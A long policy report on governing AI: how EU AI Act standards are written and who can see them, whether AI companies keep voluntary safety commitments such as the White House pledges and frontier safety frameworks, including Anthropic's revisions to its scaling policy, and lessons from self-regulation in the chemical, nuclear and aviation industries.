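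Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the 2024 judgment therefore does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, and that disclosing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This position is legally coherent, but it means the public gains a right to see the text only after the committee has made its choices. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by letting anyone comment on a draft, but commenters still cannot find out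 who wrote it.

The two sides also disagreed about who sits on the committee. The Commission pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, but it holds no official statistics. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether an "independent" is, for example, a consultant whose clients are technology companies.

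Some experts can give standards work far more time than others, so counting experts would not show who has the most influence. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards of every kind, which is less than half of what one specialist at a top AI company can earn.

Still, groups outside the large companies have some power on the committee. An association of small businesses chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286 and that is writing the risk management standard. The trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

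The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

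Anjinho was investigating the Commission, not the committee, so her decision does not establish whether large companies dominate the committee. It also does not give the public a right to the working documents. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Legislators could settle this in the new regulation on European standardisation that the Commission has proposed. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

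### General-purpose models

The gap between law and standards is wider for general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the most capable ones to be tested with "standardised protocols and tools", but the Act does not name any. The standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing do not fill the gap, because they are for high-risk systems.

A product like the hiring tool involves both kinds of rule. The Joint Research Centre expects the high-risk standards to apply to systems that contain a general-purpose model. The company that sells the hiring tool will therefore have standards for testing the whole system, but the company that built the language model inside it has none for the tests that Article 55 requires.

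Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. But the Commission says that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, which contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues' account of the code.

The EU did not postpone Article 55, even though standards were lacking. One practical difference from the rules for high-risk systems is that only a few companies build models capable enough to fall under Article 55, so the AI Office can discuss with each of them which tests are good enough. Far more companies make high-risk systems, and authorities in 27 countries will supervise them. Without a common standard, a test that satisfies the authority in one country might not satisfy the authority in another.

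### Should the duties have waited for the standards?

Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards every developer would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have to judge evidence they could not easily compare. Under the EU's radio equipment rules, for example, no harmonised standard covered some of the cybersecurity duties until 2025, and Smith reports that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments instead of checking their own products. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, so starting the AI Act's duties on time could have strengthened the companies that critics already consider too powerful.

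However, the delay means that job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against bad hiring software. They can still rely on older discrimination laws, but those do not require developers to test their tools before selling them. Standards can also take a very long time to finish. Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has taken over a decade, and cement changes much more slowly than AI.

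The EU had other options. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. Using this power would move the political choices from a private committee to a public body, though one that is short of AI specialists. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. For medical devices, the EU has let companies use "state-of-the-art" standards while they wait for harmonised ones.

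The case for waiting is also much stronger for some duties than for others. A developer can start logging the time of each decision, the version of the system and what the user did without a European standard. It has more reason to complain about having to make its system appropriately accurate if nobody has explained what that means. The EU could have started the record-keeping duties on time and postponed only those that depend on agreed measurements.

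The standards also may not give companies the certainty they are waiting for. If the general standards leave each sector to set its own numerical limits, the maker of the hiring tool could have an approved procedure for choosing a measure of fairness by December 2027 and still not know how large a gap between men and women a regulator will accept.

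## Do AI companies keep the promises they make?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises, mainly promises to publish something. Outsiders usually can't tell whether companies have kept promises about how they build, test and guard their models. Anthropic made the most demanding promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It replaced that promise with a much narrower one in February 2026, before it had needed to pause.

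### Ethics codes

The first promises were ethics codes, which list principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. By 2019, companies, governments and other groups had issued at least 84 sets of AI principles. That year the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that such codes would change little by themselves.

Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine because the AI codes closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics: respect people's choices, do good, avoid harm and be just. These principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of care. Doctors also have long-established professional norms and tested ways of turning principles into treatment decisions, and a doctor who ignores them can lose the licence to practise. AI developers had none of these supports.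 An engineer answers to an employer and has no licence to lose, and "fairness" can describe opposite choices, as it does for the hiring tool.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) describes an experiment with 63 students and 105 professional software developers. The researchers gave them 11 short scenarios that each called for an ethical decision, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They found no difference between those participants' decisions and everyone else's.

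With 84 people in each of two groups, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. A gap of up to about 15 percentage points on a single yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. The experiment also tested a code that nobody enforced, and Mittelstadt expected principles to fail under those conditions.

Later research has looked at companies instead of individuals, and asks whether they give anyone the power to apply their principles. Sixteen AI companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. By the end of 2024, only Google and Inflection had published evidence of doing so, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

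### The White House commitments of 2023

That promise was part of a set of eight commitments, which were more specific than an ethics code. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made them in July 2023. Eight more signed in September and Apple signed a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, labeling AI-generated audio and images, and reporting what models can and cannot do. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the companies.

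Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each company, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit the 17% in its abstract.)

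Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two researchers scored everything separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or roughly seven per company, before the whole team settled the disputes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores differ by only one indicator. A company's total also depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so a company could score 90% overall with no evidence that it protects its weights from theft.

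Some of the high marks were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half made no models that produce either, and so tended to pass automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not define what protecting children would involve.

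The study measures what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it, and a company can get the point by publishing a security policy that it ignores. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a company could keep most of the others without publishing anything. Companies also have a good reason to withhold details of how they protect their model weights, since those details could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

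Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they have been kept, and that companies report publicly on their progress, for instance after six months. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done nothing or has kept its promise without publicizing it.

### How a frontier safety framework works

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, a commitment that is easier to check. Twelve had done so, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six others had made the commitment but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

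A framework is a set of if-then rules that a company writes before it knows how capable its next model will be. Ideally, the company first sets a risk tolerance, which is the most harm it is willing to risk, such as a given probability of a certain number of deaths. It then works out which model abilities would raise the risk above that level and which safeguards would lower it again. The table shows one rule from threshold to decision, based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's account of how it has applied earlier versions.

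| Step | What the framework should settle | Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Which ability makes a model dangerous | The model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage |
| Test | How the company finds out whether a model has that ability | Quick tests of biological knowledge, and a long trial in a laboratory |
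| Required safeguard | What must be in place, and how well it must work | Filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the weights |
| Decision | Who decides, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide; Anthropic switched these safeguards on in May 2025 |

A safeguard needs its own threshold for how well it must work. If a company decides that its filters must stop 99% of dangerous requests, and tests show that they stop 95%, it should delay the model's release until they reach 99%. If the framework only listed "filters" as a safeguard, the company could release the model and still truthfully say that it had followed its rules.

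Testing has proved a weak point. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies are slow. Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

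### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

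The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies for each criterion. For example, if one company scores 60% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 60%, each averages 30%, but a company that copied the best of both would score 60%.

| Area | Example of a criterion | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
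|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A process for finding risks that nobody has listed yet | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A stated limit on acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards against theft and misuse | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | A senior executive responsible for risk | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest in governance, where the methods already exist. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet only one of the 12 companies, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management committee for AI risk. Seven companies' frameworks did not mention internal audit. Even the combined best practice scores only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to set and measure an acceptable level of risk from AI. Companies could quickly raise their governance scores with more effort,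 but better risk analysis may have to wait for research.

None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Most left themselves discretion over whether to pause development, and several judged risk relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold, for example, applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

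The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that a new industry will fall short of practices that others took decades to develop. They scored the frameworks on what they include, not on its quality, so a company could score well with a capability threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. Scoring also took judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

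Different evidence can also change the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that assessed a broader range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Companies outside the top five developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because promises are easier to make when a company's models are less capable and it is less likely to have to act on them. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

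Like the White House study, this one examines documents, and in at least one clear case a company's conduct did not match them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its framework that it would share test results, but in July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, released in August, did not include them.

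Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer that year. One threshold had covered AI that substantially speeds up AI development, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. Outsiders could try to check whether the pace had doubled, but "substantially" could mean almost anything. The new version also lets Google DeepMind justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models. Such changes may reflect lessons learned, and a company can improve its practices while simplifying its public documents. But Stelling and colleagues complain that neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

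### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to trace because the company has explained its changes in more detail than most. In the first version, from September 2023, the company said its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The table lists selected changes since the first version.

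| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; a general case that a model is safely below a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and fixed tests become outdated |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more commitment to define the next safety level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
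| 2.2, May 2025 | The main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | For the risks that standard addresses, theft by staff mattered less than other routes to harm |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause whatever competitors do; new risk reports, public goals and some outside review | One company cannot make the whole industry safe |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A revised threshold for AI-accelerated research | Unclear whether steady or slowing progress could count |

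Each reason is plausible, but the first four changes all removed or loosened a rule. The May 2025 change narrowed a security standard just before Anthropic first applied it that same month. Other revisions added rules, such as a 2024 threshold for models that speed up AI research and a way for staff to report breaches.

Anthropic has also admitted to breaking its own rules. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed between rounds. That may well have been sensible, since it said the extra days had produced better tests. But the example shows that a self-regulated company, unlike a regulated one, can change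 a rule it has failed to follow.

The February 2026 version went much further. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds were so ambiguous that crossing one would not persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead of safety. And one company might not be able to build the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for future models. For example, according to a RAND report it cited, security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

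These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that about itself. If they all follow the same reasoning, none of them will pause. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective problem and says the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers. In June 2026 it said it would support a pause if several leading companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

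Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

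In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some of them conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The damage may therefore extend beyond Anthropic, since a government deciding whether to rely on a company's promise now knows that the company may drop it before keeping it becomes expensive.

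However, the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that the May 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk from AI and pressed the US government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite made that exception close to the general rule.

In effect, the rewrite replaced a promise about Anthropic's conduct with several promises about disclosure and procedure, which outsiders can check more easily. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, say so if it has redacted anything, and show the full report to at least 200 employees. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors, its board and a separate trust must approve.

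### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The first big test of the new version came within nine months. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

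"Double" here means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently. Their effective computing power then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in a year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled if the 81-fold growth happens in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because twice the effort may not bring twice the progress.

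In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 for a factor of two. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR thought that Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

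METR published a broader review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, gave her own reading of the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argued that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

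On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the pace of the company's research.

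There is good reason to act on a forecast, because test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind those scores is finished. Anthropic admitted in a filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing the evidence, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it.

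Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists what it plans to do instead: research into much stronger security, central records of all critical AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, better testing of its safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports on the results. Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place before going further, or invoke the exception about competitors.

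It is also unclear which of the policy's stricter promises now apply. The two promises to delay and the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted reports depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, but its November decision was about the pace of research, not about any one model. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic announced the decision in an amendment to its prospectus for a public share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares are legally barred from misleading investors about important risks, so securities law may partly explain the disclosure. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised its wording twice in 2026, held the evidence and decided when it had crossed the threshold. But it also let METR see confidential data and reached a conclusion that raises awkward questions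 about its safeguards.

### What self-regulation has delivered

The best evidence for self-regulation comes from safeguards that companies added because of their own tests. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says that its framework pushed it to build better filters, and that staff took safeguards more seriously when a launch depended on them. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps finding gaps, which suggests that a skilled and patient attacker can often succeed.

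Companies have also restricted releases. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos from general release over fears of hacking. None of the four capability thresholds in its policy is about hacking, so the decision seems to owe more to the company's judgement than to its policy. Another company could have chosen differently without breaking any promise.

Published test results are another benefit, though companies sometimes have other reasons to publish. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Reporting information that might put customers off is a better test of whether a company keeps its promises. OpenAI, the highest scorer, did not get the points for reporting its models' limitations or their appropriate uses.

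OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have one. This may be the most lasting result of self-regulation, since companies tried out the rules before legislators copied them. Anthropic had hoped for this. It had also hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act as models became more dangerous, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen.

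Researchers can't easily tell how much of this companies would have done without the promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' study, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. But its members include some of the largest companies in the study, which have more staff to write safety documents and more reason to worry about regulation. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments also scored higher than those that joined later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Researchers would need records of each company's practices from before July 2023 to separate the effect of the promises from what companies already did, and the White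 House did not ask for any.

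## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

The US nuclear power industry has apparently policed itself successfully since 1979, backed by a strong regulator. The US chemical industry tried to police itself without penalties, and the companies that joined its scheme improved no faster than those that stayed out. The US aviation regulator relied on Boeing's own staff to certify much of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed after the model was approved. AI companies lack most of the conditions that helped the nuclear scheme.

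### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to follow its ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

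The codes covered companies' practices rather than their results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One CMA board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

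King and Lenox had data from before companies made their promise, which researchers lack for AI companies' promises. Since 1987, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

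Simple totals would have been misleading, because large factories emit more and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit, separately for each branch of the industry and each year:

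relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They put the results on a common scale and averaged them across each firm's facilities, giving larger facilities more weight. A firm with a positive score was dirtier than its peers.

Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and their relative performance then improved more slowly. Non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1989 than before, while members cut theirs only about two points faster. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, so the Chemical Manufacturers Association could truthfully have advertised large reductions that had little to do with its programme.

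It is less certain that membership made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own average, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so this method had few membership changes to measure. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other companies. King and Lenox suggest that it may even have done more to improve the companies that had not joined, by drawing attention to them.

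### Why poor performers join

Large and well-known companies had reason to join Responsible Care because a bad reputation for the industry would hurt them the most. Heavy polluters had other reasons. They could learn more from their peers, and membership gave them some protection from critics, since after an accident they could say they had followed accepted industry practice.

Suppose that joining a scheme costs a company $100,000 in paperwork and that cutting its pollution would cost $5 million. If nobody checks, a company that does only the paperwork gets the same badge as a cleaner rival that also spends the $5 million. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the companies with the most to hide, and moral hazard when members make less effort because membership protects them. King and Lenox found signs of both in the scheme they studied, but no rush of dirty companies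 to join after 1990 and no mass departure of clean ones.

They suggested that outside checks might solve the problem, and the programme required third-party certification from 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Neither result rules out a small benefit. One possible explanation is that a certifier can only check what the rules require, and the original codes did not require any particular level of emissions.

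### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter public regulation. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit. The utilities fund it, and their chief executives make up most of its board.

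The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or two on its report. It also watched the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies.

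INPO then graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual conference, its president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At the dinner, in front of the other guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1. About 40% of plants got that grade, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

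Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure, which the commission thought had worked better than the threat of expulsion. But chemical executives had to judge each other mostly by self-assessments, whereas nuclear executives saw grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks inside the plant.

INPO's grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, charges less for plants with top grades. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. As of 2011, no utility had tried to leave INPO.

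The strongest pressure comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can order a plant to shut down. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) includes a chapter by INPO on how the two organizations work together. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it, and has to make sure the NRC finds out if the utility does not. INPO can also take a problem to a utility's board or suspend its membership.

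From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. The episode gave INPO a reputation for power, but INPO had needed the NRC's help.

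INPO also pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it does not have the expertise gap of many government agencies. Its budget is about $110 million a year, 11 times that of the US government's AI testing centre. Unlike the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main standard-setter, INPO does not lobby for its industry. Oil industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The government had turned many of those standards into regulations, so the regulations were weak too.

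### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

US nuclear plants became much safer after 1979. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, the rate of collective radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. But every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, and public regulation changed over the same period. For these reasons, the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

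One drawback of INPO's methods is that it keeps its reports secret. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had not issued its own safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, so the warnings reached the utilities but not the public. Secrecy probably makes utilities more candid with inspectors, but it also means outsiders have to trust a body that the industry pays for. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether such a body can be impartial.

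Some members challenged even INPO's authority during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more power, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft in the US, does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve technical work on its behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised this arrangement in 2011 as a good way to share experts. Major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although there were at least ten times as many flights. Delegation was only one of many possible reasons, but it had not prevented a large improvement in safety.

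Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS did so repeatedly before two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

Boeing did not classify its MCAS software as critical to safety. In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure said that Boeing had played down the fact that MCAS was a new system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the software, but that Boeing did not fix the problems. So people inside the company had the necessary expertise, but the regulator did not fully benefit from it.

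The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed the FAA. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) refers to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee objected that the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work had a conflict of interest, since Boeing was under pressure to finish the 737 Max. It also found that the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, as reported in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The FAA had found that the aircraft met the existing standards, but the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the problem was that it was "compliant and not safe".

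The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and not everyone agreed that delegation was to blame. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary warned that radical changes could undermine the collaboration and expertise behind aviation's safety record, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person an airliner manufacturer selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those people face penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could.

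### When companies follow through

INPO and Responsible Care are only two schemes, but *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) covers a larger number of companies. It studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which carried out their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

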